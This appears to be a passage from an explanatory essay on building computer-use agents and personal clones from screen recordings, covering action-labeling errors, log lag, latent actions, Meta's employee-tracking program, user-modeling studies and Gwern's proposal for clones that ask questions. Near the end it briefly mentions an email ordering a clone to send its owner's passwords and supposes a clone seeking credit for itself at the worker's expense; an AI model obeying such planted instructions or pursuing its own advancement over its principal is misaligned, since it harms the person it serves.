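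Averages can also hide a failure on rare actions. In Trackmania, players press the accelerator four times as often as either steering key, so a labeler can get a respectable overall score even if it can't detect steering. If a key is down in 1% of frames, a labeler that never reports it is right 99% of the time but has an F1 of 0 for that key. Pillai and colleagues report accuracy of 94% on Trackmania and 91% on Cyberpunk 2077, but the average F1 fell further, from 0.79 to 0.62.

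VideoAgentTrek has the same problem. Its detector's F1 is 0.86 for scrolls but only 0.14 for single key presses. People made 842 such presses in the test recordings, and the detector reported 177, of which about 71 were right. A clone trained on these labels would get about a fifth as many key presses as people made, and most of those labels would be wrong. The training logs contained about three times as many key events as scrolls, so a shortage of examples is probably not the main cause. Lu and colleagues attribute the low score to the faint visual evidence that key presses leave.

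Lu and colleagues extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 tutorials. In their tests, the detector found about 70% of actions, and the second model described about 66% of the detected ones correctly. If both figures hold for the whole collection, only around 46% of people's actions were detected and described correctly. Training on this data before the human demonstrations still raised the success rate from 9.3% to 14.1% with a limit of 20 steps, and to 15.8% with a limit of 50. Without the video data, raising the limit made no difference.

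VideoAgentTrek also used GPT-5 to write a reason for each step, based on the action, the screen before and after it, and a transcript of what the narrator said within a minute of it. These reasons may be more informative than those Claude wrote for OpenCUA from screenshots and logged actions, because a narrator may say why she is opening a menu. However, she is speaking to an audience and may be opening the menu only to demonstrate it.

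Watch and Learn provides the best evidence that label accuracy matters, because Song and colleagues labeled the same videos in two ways. Their own labeler got 91.7% of test actions right, compared with 72.3% for TongUI, an existing pipeline. They trained the agent UI-TARS on each set of labels. On a benchmark of Windows tasks, its success rate rose from 18.1% to 24.0% with their labels but fell to 12.9% with TongUI's. TongUI's labels did help Qwen 2.5-VL, a general model that could hardly use a computer before this training. Noisy labels may therefore help a model that lacks basic computer skills but harm one that already has them.

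In D2E, Choi and colleagues trained one model on 259 hours of human play and another on the same play plus 1,055 hours of labeled video, then taught both to control robots. The labeled video helped with navigation, especially when the instructions were misleading, but hurt control of a robot arm. Their explanation is that navigation depends more on planning, while handling objects requires precise examples.

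Labeling can also take a lot of computing power. The released version of D2E's labeler, open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B*, takes about six seconds on a high-end graphics processor to label each second of video. At that speed, labeling VPT's 70,000 hours of video would take one processor about 48 years.

### What the pixels do not show

Different inputs can produce the same picture, and a labeler then has to guess between them.

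| What the person does | What the video shows |
|---|---|
| Copies an order number with Ctrl+C | No change until she pastes it |
| Steers a car that is pressed against a wall | At most a slight turn of the wheels |
| Brakes while the car is in the air | No immediate change |
| Saves with a shortcut or through a menu | The same saved file, and the menu only if a frame catches it |
| Holds down Y for 70 or 110 milliseconds | The same letter "y" |
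| Turns the view with a large or small hand movement | The same turn, if the mouse sensitivity differs |

Later frames can resolve some of these cases. Standard Intelligence points out that nobody can label a copy command until the paste appears, which is one reason its labeler processes the whole clip at once. But a worker may copy an order number in case he needs it and never paste it. A record of the copy command would be evidence that he considered using the number, but the video contains no trace of the command.

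A short sample of the player's real inputs can also make the labels more accurate. In Battlefield 6, D2E's labeler initially misjudged the size of mouse movements by a factor of more than three. After it received such a sample, the error fell to about 7%.

A clone that only has to complete a task does not always need the missing inputs. If two inputs have the same effects now and later, it can use either. Problems arise when an input's effects appear only after the labeler's clip has ended. Pillai and colleagues mention actions that use up a limited resource or add an item to an inventory. Their labeler processes a quarter of a second of play, so it can't connect such a key press with what happens a minute later.

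Consistent labeling mistakes are worse than random ones. If a labeler gets a random 10% of steering inputs wrong, the correct input is still by far the most common in the data, so a clone that picks the likeliest action will get it right. But Pillai and colleagues' labeler labeled a driver backing up to the right, away from a barrier, as driving forward to the left, because the camera's motion was misleading. If it makes that mistake every time, a clone trained on its labels will learn to drive into the barrier when it is stuck, and more video labeled the same way will reinforce the error.

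A labeler could recover the actions in the refund fairly well, because the abandoned "no", its deletion, the pause and the path of the pointer are all visible on the screen. It couldn't recover how long the worker held each key, and its timing would be only as precise as the frame rate allows. p(doom)'s labeler assigns each action to the last frame before its effect. At five frames a second, all three letters of "yes" could fall between two neighboring frames, so the typing rhythm would be lost. The same labeler predicts the direction of mouse movements almost exactly, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, but the low R² shows that it predicts their length much less reliably.

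### The labeler's vocabulary limits the clone

A clone can't learn an action that its labeler never outputs. If the labels contain only clicks, releases, scrolls, typing, waits and movements, the training loss pushes the probability of every other action toward zero, and more video labeled the same way would push it closer.

*Watch and Learn* uses exactly this vocabulary, with no keyboard shortcuts. Scripts gathered its data from web pages, where shortcuts are rare. Its appendix argues that the omission matters little, since most shortcuts have an equivalent button or menu item. If several sequences of inputs look the same on the screen, the method picks the shortest one. It also removes training examples in which fewer than 50 pixels changed, except for waits, so a script's click with no visible effect would be left out.

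These are sensible choices for an agent that has to finish tasks, but they can erase differences between people. Suppose one support worker sends replies with Ctrl+Enter and another clicks Send. The labeler can only assign actions from its vocabulary, and "click" is probably the closest match for Ctrl+Enter. The clone would then learn that both workers use the mouse. The labels could misrepresent nearly everything blind people do, since they used very different inputs from sighted people in the study of computer sessions by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues.

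A larger vocabulary helps only if the labeler can recognize the additional actions. p(doom)'s labeler can label shortcuts such as Cmd+S, but it was trained on Mac recordings and can confuse Cmd with Ctrl on Windows. VideoAgentTrek can label key presses but misses 92% of them. A clone trained on its labels could learn to press keys, but would do so far too rarely. Mixing in some logged recordings is an obvious remedy, and Standard Intelligence says it will consider this for later models.

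### When the log runs late

ByteDance's *Game-TARS* warns that a clone can accidentally become an inverse dynamics model when the log of inputs lags behind the video. Suppose a player presses W and her character starts to walk, but the software records the press 100 milliseconds late. The training data then pair "press W" with a frame in which the character is already walking. The clone learns to press W when it sees walking, so in play it waits for movement that only its own key press could cause.

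Choi and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how little delay this takes. They began with a model that predicts each action from earlier frames and actions, as a clone does. Then they let it see slightly further ahead in the video:

| Extra video the model sees | Keyboard accuracy | Correlation with real sideways mouse movement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 0.11 |
| 50 milliseconds | 49% | 0.80 |
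| 100 milliseconds | 73% | 0.80 |
| 150 milliseconds | 77% | 0.89 |
| 200 milliseconds | 74% | 0.89 |

They did this on purpose, to build a labeler. But if a log runs just 100 milliseconds late, or two frames at 20 frames a second, a clone also sees frames from after the action it is supposed to predict. An engineer would see keyboard accuracy nearly double and might conclude that the clone was excellent. Held-out recordings wouldn't reveal the fault, because their logs run late too.

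Unlike the clones that copy their previous action, this one infers the action from the image, so hiding its past inputs would not help. One could check for this by giving it frames from 100 or 200 milliseconds earlier. If the person was responding to the screen, accuracy should fall only a little, since people need longer than that to react to most things. A large drop would suggest that the clone had been using the visible effects of the action to predict it. OpenCUA avoids the same error by taking the screenshot from before the pointer starts moving toward its target.

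### Codes learned without any logs

Latent actions are codes that a model learns for the changes between video frames. Unlike the similar learned codes in the OpenHA comparison, which summarized logged inputs, latent actions come from video alone. Morin and colleagues describe the method through LAPO, an algorithm with three stages.

In the first stage, one network looks at a frame s and the next frame s′ and writes a code z. A second network receives only s and z and tries to reconstruct s′. The two train together:

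minimize ‖s′ − f(s, z)‖², with z = h(s, s′)

The code can take only a limited number of values, so that the first network can't encode the whole next frame in it. In a simple game, the most compact description of what changed is often the player's action, such as "moved left". In the second stage, a policy learns to predict the code from the current frame. The third stage uses a small amount of logged play to translate the codes into real key presses.

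LAPO learned from 8 million frames of simple games, and Pillai and colleagues note that a later system, Genie, applied the idea to 30,000 hours of video. They also explain that the action codes these systems learn can't replace a log because, although the codes may be enough to reproduce the behavior in the video, they don't identify which keys the player pressed. Two keys with the same visible effect would share a code.

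Morin and colleagues improved LAPO by changing the order of the last two stages. Their version translates the codes while both frames are still available, labels all of the video with the result, and only then trains the policy. It therefore uses the few logged examples for the easier problem of identifying an action that has already happened. It outperformed the original on a set of 16 games.

The method depends on the action causing most of the change on screen, which isn't guaranteed on most screens. If a 300-by-250-pixel advertisement beside the refund form switches to a new picture, up to 75,000 pixels change, while a typed letter might change 100. The training objective therefore rewards a code far more for describing the advertisement than for describing the letter.

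*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin et al., 2025) demonstrated this problem using simulated robots with distractions such as moving backgrounds. LAPO did poorly because its codes partly described the distractions instead of the robot's actions. Supplying the true actions for as little as 2.5% of the data during the first stage made the resulting policies several times better. Latent actions are appealing because they need no log at that stage, but a small log still seems worth having for realistic video.

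### Predicting a future before choosing an action

Labelers work well because they can see what an action led to. A clone at work can't, but it can predict a future and then ask which action leads there. Models that do this are called predictive inverse dynamics models. Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?*, studied when the extra step is worthwhile. Such a model has two parts:

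π(a | s) = Σ p(s′ | s) × h(a | s, s′),  summed over possible futures s′

The predictor p gives a probability to each situation s′ that may follow the current situation s. The inverse dynamics model h then chooses an action that leads from s to s′. Microsoft Research's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* (2026) describes the predicted future as a way to make intent explicit, because the model predicts what an expert would try to achieve before it chooses an action.

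Schäfer and colleagues express the possible benefit as

Δ = average over s of Var( E[a | s, s′] )

where the variance is over the futures that may follow s. Suppose half of the players at a fork go left, recorded as −1, and half go right, recorded as +1. A clone that outputs a single number averages the two and chooses 0, so its squared error is 1. If the model knows which path the player will reach, it can choose −1 or +1 correctly and has no error, so Δ is 1. When every player does the same thing, Δ is 0 and knowing the future doesn't help.

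During play, the model must rely on its own prediction of the future, which may be wrong. In theory, if the two methods are otherwise equally biased, the predictive model needs no more demonstrations than the clone as long as the squared bias added by prediction errors stays below Δ. Microsoft Research acknowledges that the predictive model can do worse than an ordinary clone when its predictions are unreliable.

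The experiments used small sets of human recordings. In four simple navigation tasks, an ordinary clone needed on average three times as many demonstrations, and up to five times as many, to match the predictive model. A harder test was a 36-second tour of a practice level in the game *Bleeding Edge*, with 11 points to pass and an unpredictable network delay. The clone needed 66% more demonstrations than the predictive model to succeed 80% of the time. In one of Microsoft's videos, the player goes straight up a ramp on the first visit and turns right on the second, and the predictive model reproduces both.

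This is good evidence that a predicted future helps a model learn more from scarce demonstrations, but weaker evidence that the model represents what a person wants. Morin and colleagues show that with unlimited data and perfect training, a model that predicts the next frame and then infers the action ends up with the same policy as an ordinary clone. The model computes its prediction from the same observations that the clone receives, so the data-processing inequality applies here too, and the prediction can't contain any information about the person's goal that those observations lack. In the *Bleeding Edge* test, the predictor also took its predicted futures from stored demonstrations of a single task, so it did not have to infer which task the player had in mind.

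A predicted screen can represent the outcome a person wants, but not why they want it. If one worker sends "yes" to a customer out of sympathy and another does so for fear of a bad rating, the model would predict the same screen for both and choose the same click.

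## Cloning one person from recordings of their work

An inverse dynamics model can label screen recordings from thousands of strangers with the actions they took, and an agent that only has to learn how software works doesn't need to know whose recordings they were. The worker's identity matters when the clone has to stand in for one particular person. If 70% of support workers approve a certain kind of request, a clone of support workers in general does well by approving it 70% of the time, but a clone of one worker has to approve the requests that he would approve. Ideally it would also approve them for his reasons, because otherwise it will make mistakes when the shop changes its rules.

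### What Meta recorded

In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it would log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on their work computers to train its models. The program, called the Model Capability Initiative, would run on work-related apps and websites and take occasional screenshots, according to internal memos seen by Reuters and reported in Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026).

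Meta wanted to teach AI models the general skill of using a computer, not to copy individuals. The announcement quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) said that AI models still struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Models that label video also tend to miss shortcuts, so a log of real keystrokes would supply data that those labels lack.

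For cloning one person, such a log has detailed actions but sparse observations. If the software took a snapshot once a minute, for example, most clicks would have coordinates but no image of what the employee clicked on. Anything she read between snapshots would be an unobserved confounder, even if the software timed her keystrokes precisely.

Meta's head of technology, Andrew Bosworth, initially told staff that they could not opt out of tracking on a work laptop. After more than 1,500 of them signed a petition, the company let them pause it for 30 minutes at a time, as The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reported. Employees worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. The pauses gave them some protection but would also bias the data, because people would pause for sensitive tasks and a clone would get few examples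 of how they handle those.

Meta halted the program on June 22 because anyone at the company could read sensitive data from it, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the exposed material included private conversations and performance data, and that one employee also mentioned tax and medical records. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of it. The program was still suspended in September, and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the program returned.

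It is unclear whether the recordings ever trained a model. Business Standard reports that Meta has not explained how it used them. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) finds that published accounts contradict each other and takes neither side. The program therefore provides no evidence about what a clone can learn from such recordings.

### From screenshots to statements about a person

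Academic researchers have worked with far fewer people but published their results. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns screenshots, emails and other records into written statements about the user, each with a confidence score. From a wedding invitation, it might conclude with full confidence that the user is invited to a friend's wedding, and with a confidence of 0.4 that the user needs a suit. As new records arrive, the system looks up related older statements and revises them.

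To test the method, 18 people each supplied 200 emails and judged whether ten of the resulting statements were true. On average, they judged 76% to be true. A version that never revisited older statements reached 74%, which is not a significant difference.

The confidence scores were more informative at the top of the scale, where every statement was correct. Their overall Brier score was 0.17. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. The version that revised statements without looking up the relevant older ones did much worse, at 0.36. But giving every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored about 0.18, so the confidence scores weren't much better than using the average every time.

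In one case, the system mistook the content of a phishing email for the participant's own interest. An inbox mostly records what other people did. A system that doesn't separate what arrived from what the owner opened, answered or deleted has a poor record of the owner's actions, even if it has plenty of text.

The participants were also judging statements about themselves, so they could confirm that certain notifications annoyed them but couldn't confirm a motive they had never noticed. And true statements about a person don't necessarily help predict what that person will do. The group tested whether they do in its next project.

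### Predicting the next two minutes

*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) uses four weeks of phone screenshots from 20 people. A vision-language model turned 1,837 hours of phone use into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering roughly 15 seconds. A model named LongNAP uses the last 16 descriptions to predict the next eight, or about two minutes of activity.

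The average person's two weeks of training data contained about 46 hours of phone use. At 20 choices a second, that would be 3.3 million actions, but it comes to only about 9,100 descriptions, each of which gives some information about what the person was doing. This is probably one reason a model could learn anything useful from so little data about one person.

The descriptions leave out some short actions. On three desktop recordings, the researchers compared automatic descriptions with human-written ones. Descriptions made from screenshots alone scored 0.60 for similarity, and adding logged keyboard and mouse events raised the score to 0.70. The researchers attribute the difference to brief, keyboard-heavy actions, such as a single terminal command. The phone recordings had no input log, so both the training data and the answers used to grade LongNAP probably contain errors.

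LongNAP makes a prediction in four steps:

1. It writes a short guess about what the person is doing.
2. It uses the guess to search a memory of that person's earlier activity and its own earlier reasoning.
3. It writes a longer passage that takes the search results into account.
4. It predicts the next eight actions.

In training, a second language model compares the prediction with what the person did and gives a score from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring predictions more likely, and the reasoning behind the best of four attempts goes into the memory. A score of 0.5 means roughly that the activities match but some details or their order don't. The average scores on the fourth week were:

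| Method | Similarity to what the person did |
|---|---|
| Small model without further training | 0.18 |
| The same model, cloned on the person's actions | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash with examples from the person's past | 0.27 |
| LongNAP, built on the small model | 0.38 |

This comparison favors LongNAP because it was trained on scores from the same judge that graded the test. But two of the researchers compared predictions by hand and preferred LongNAP's 79% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. LongNAP is still often wrong. Only 17.1% of its predictions scored at least 0.5, rising to about 26% for its most confident predictions.

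LongNAP also learns something slightly different from a behavioral clone. If someone responds to bad news by messaging colleagues 70% of the time and watching videos 30% of the time, a clone learns those frequencies. LongNAP is rewarded when its prediction is similar to what the person did, so it does best by always predicting the messages. Its guesses improve, but it may be worse at representing how often the person watches videos.

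After training on one week of one user's mouse and keyboard logs, the small network in *A Click Ahead* (2023) correctly predicted 34.63% of the user's next actions, choosing each from a fixed list of almost 500. LongNAP scores lower, but it has to describe two minutes of activity in free text. The difference in accuracy probably has more to do with the action spaces than with how much either model learned about its user.

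### Whether the inferred reasons helped

Shaikh and colleagues retrained LongNAP without written reasoning for five of the 20 people. The average score fell from 0.38 to 0.30, and all five models got worse. When they removed the memory search instead, the average fell to 0.32, though one person's model improved slightly.

The reasoning improved prediction, but part of the benefit may come from better searching. The first passages averaged ten tokens and came to resemble search queries, such as "ice cream salted caramel youtube". Without them, the model had to search with a description of the current activity.

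The longer passages mostly describe habits. One passage, about a person who used the phone almost entirely to fill in surveys, describes his "habitual and possibly patterned behavior of completing surveys". That helps to predict another survey, but it doesn't show whether he fills them in because he needs the money or because he is bored. His model had one of the two highest scores, 0.46, but ordinary cloning had already reached 0.40. A model can therefore be most accurate for someone whose actions can be predicted almost without knowing his reasons. The researchers leave open whether the inferred reasons are true.

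### Gwern's proposal to ask

Recording the survey-taker for another year would mostly add more surveys. *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) argues that logs in general have this limit, because everyday life is predictable and people rarely face strange choices or examine their own preferences. A worker who approves 99% of routine requests reveals only about 0.08 bits per decision, because an observer could nearly always guess the answer. A well-chosen yes-or-no question can reveal up to one bit.

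Gwern, a writer and researcher, wants a language model that emulates one person's personality, values and preferences and then does much of that person's work. It would start from everything the person has written and recorded. After that, it would learn in three ways:

- When the clone makes a mistake, the person corrects it.
- When it is unsure what the person would want, it asks before acting.
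- In quiet periods, it looks for questions whose answers would teach it the most.

The model trains on each answer as it arrives, a technique called dynamic evaluation, so it should not need the same correction twice. Today's chatbots mostly can't do this because their weights stay fixed between releases. Corrections also help keep errors from compounding.

The clone would consist of several models trained separately on the same person, and it should ask the person questions where the models' predictions differ. Gwern also describes a prompt that he already uses for interviews. A language model reads a text, generates many questions for its author, writes several possible answers to each, and only then picks the most interesting question, because a question whose answer is easy to guess isn't worth the person's time.

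Choosing the questions can save a great deal of data. Say a worker accepts late requests up to some fixed day between day 31 and day 94, and nobody knows which. There are 64 possibilities, and six questions can find the right one if each cuts the remaining range in half. If the clone only watches requests that arrive at random over the same period, six of them leave an average uncertainty of 16 days, and narrowing it to one day takes about 126. In practice most late requests probably come soon after the deadline, so a cutoff on day 80 might stay hidden for years. (People are less consistent than this, and noisy answers would reduce the advantage.)

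Gwern expects the questions to be frequent at first and then fall to a few hard ones a day. He thinks the clone could eventually do more than 99% of its work without supervision, but the essay offers no experiment to support this figure. The planned prototype would train on about a gigabyte of Gwern's own writing, including over a million chat messages. Several versions would predict his answers to new questions, and the worst one would be replaced each time. Few other people have such an archive, but Gwern hopes later versions will need much less text.

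Disagreement between models is a useful warning sign, but it can fail in the most important cases because models trained on the same log from the same starting point may share a wrong assumption. If they all wrongly attribute a worker's approvals to sympathy, their agreement won't trigger a question. The interview prompt may help, since it generates different answers even where the models would all have given the same one.

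### Testing a clone on recordings it has not seen

Gwern would have the person being cloned judge whether an answer is what they would have said, "but better". Nobody else can check that judgment, and making it takes a lot of the person's time. Testing the clone on held-out screen recordings takes less effort and requires neither an archive of writing nor any labeling. The tester hides what happened next in a recorded session, shows the clone ten posts from the person's social media feed, and asks which ones the person clicked. For a technical article, the clone could predict which sections the person read and which terms they looked up.

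LongNAP's test is similar but covers everything people did on their phones, much of it routine. Choosing among posts depends more on taste and on what someone already knows. If a person opens only one post in ten, a clone that always predicts "no click" is right 90% of the time. A better measure is how often the clone ranks the opened post first among ten. Random guessing would do so 10% of the time. The tester should also run a clone of somebody else on the same feed. If it predicts the first person's choices equally well, both clones have probably learned which posts are popular.

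Even a good result would not show why the person clicked. People open posts that they admire, posts that annoy them and posts whose headlines leave out the point. They may also read a short post in the feed without clicking, which the recording would show only as a pause in scrolling. The site also chose the posts partly from the person's earlier clicks, so the test is weak evidence of how the person would choose from posts that the site never shows them.

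The two tests can also give different results. If a person opens celebrity gossip every evening and regrets it, a clone that also opens the gossip would predict their behavior best, but they might prefer one that skips it.

### Whether a clone shares the person's values

Gwern argues that a successful emulation is trustworthy because it shares its owner's values. He thinks a person's identity lies more in their personality, values and preferences than in their memories or body. A model that represents these traits can more easily predict what the person writes and chooses, so training should build them into the model. A clone that has captured them would pursue what the person wants, and it can ask when it is unsure. Gwern also expects it to be harder to trick than a general assistant, because it would treat an email ordering it to send its owner's passwords as a strange email rather than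 an instruction.

This is partly right, and frequent corrections should bring the clone closer to what its owner wants. But accurate prediction is weak evidence of shared values, because behavior alone doesn't determine what a person wants. In the grid-world tests by Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, the best predictor of moves had learned almost nothing about the goals behind them.

Copying someone's actions can also defeat their purpose if the clone has different abilities. For example, an experienced worker might approve a request at a glance because she remembers the customer from last month. A clone that copies the quick approval without remembering the customer lacks the knowledge that made it sensible. A clone pursuing her aim would look up the order first, even though she never does. A clone with abilities she lacks has a similar problem, because the recordings contain no examples of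 how she would use them.

Gwern wants the clone's work to be like the person's but of higher quality, so the clone must know which habits to drop. Shaikh and colleagues mention people who habitually procrastinate and may not want a model that helps them do it. A log of their work shows that they procrastinate but not that they regret it. Asking people which habits they want to keep helps, but their answers can differ between the evening and the next morning, and somebody still has to decide which answer to use.

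Some wants also change meaning when another agent adopts them. A worker who wants to be promoted wants it for himself, so a clone that copies this want too literally might seek credit for itself at his expense.

How far the clone shares a worker's values depends on what the recording contains. If it contains only "approve" and "refuse", the clone can learn which requests he accepts, but many different values would fit those decisions. Keystrokes and pauses may also show which refusals he found hard. A correction is more direct evidence of his values, because he has looked at a particular act and rejected it, perhaps one he often performs himself. But it still shows what he endorses when asked, which may be kinder or stricter than what he does when he is busy.

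### One question after 10,000 refunds

The support worker who approved the late request for the cracked kettle handles 10,000 refunds in a year. He may be lenient with late requests for damaged goods because he feels sorry for the customers or because he fears bad ratings. Every customer in the log could leave a rating, and under either explanation he would approve 95% of these requests. If the clone starts with even odds between the two explanations, each approval multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95, which is 1, so they are still even after a year.

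The clone then shows him a made-up case: "This customer can't leave a rating. The kettle is cracked, the photo is clear, and the request is three days late. Do you approve it?" If he answers candidly, his yes or no settles the question that the year of recorded clicks could not.

But he may want to look kind. Let's say a sympathetic worker would answer "yes" 90% of the time and a fearful one 30%.

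| What the clone has | Probability that he acts from fear |
|---|---|
| No evidence | 50% |
| 10,000 recorded refunds | 50% |
| The refunds and the answer "no" | 88% |
| The refunds and the answer "yes" | 25% |

To be surer, the shop could switch off ratings for ten real requests of this kind. Suppose a fearful worker would then approve half of them and a sympathetic worker 95%. Ten approvals in a row would multiply the odds that he is sympathetic rather than fearful by about 600. Asking him why he approved the kettle would probably tell the clone less, because either kind of worker could truthfully answer that the photo showed a crack.
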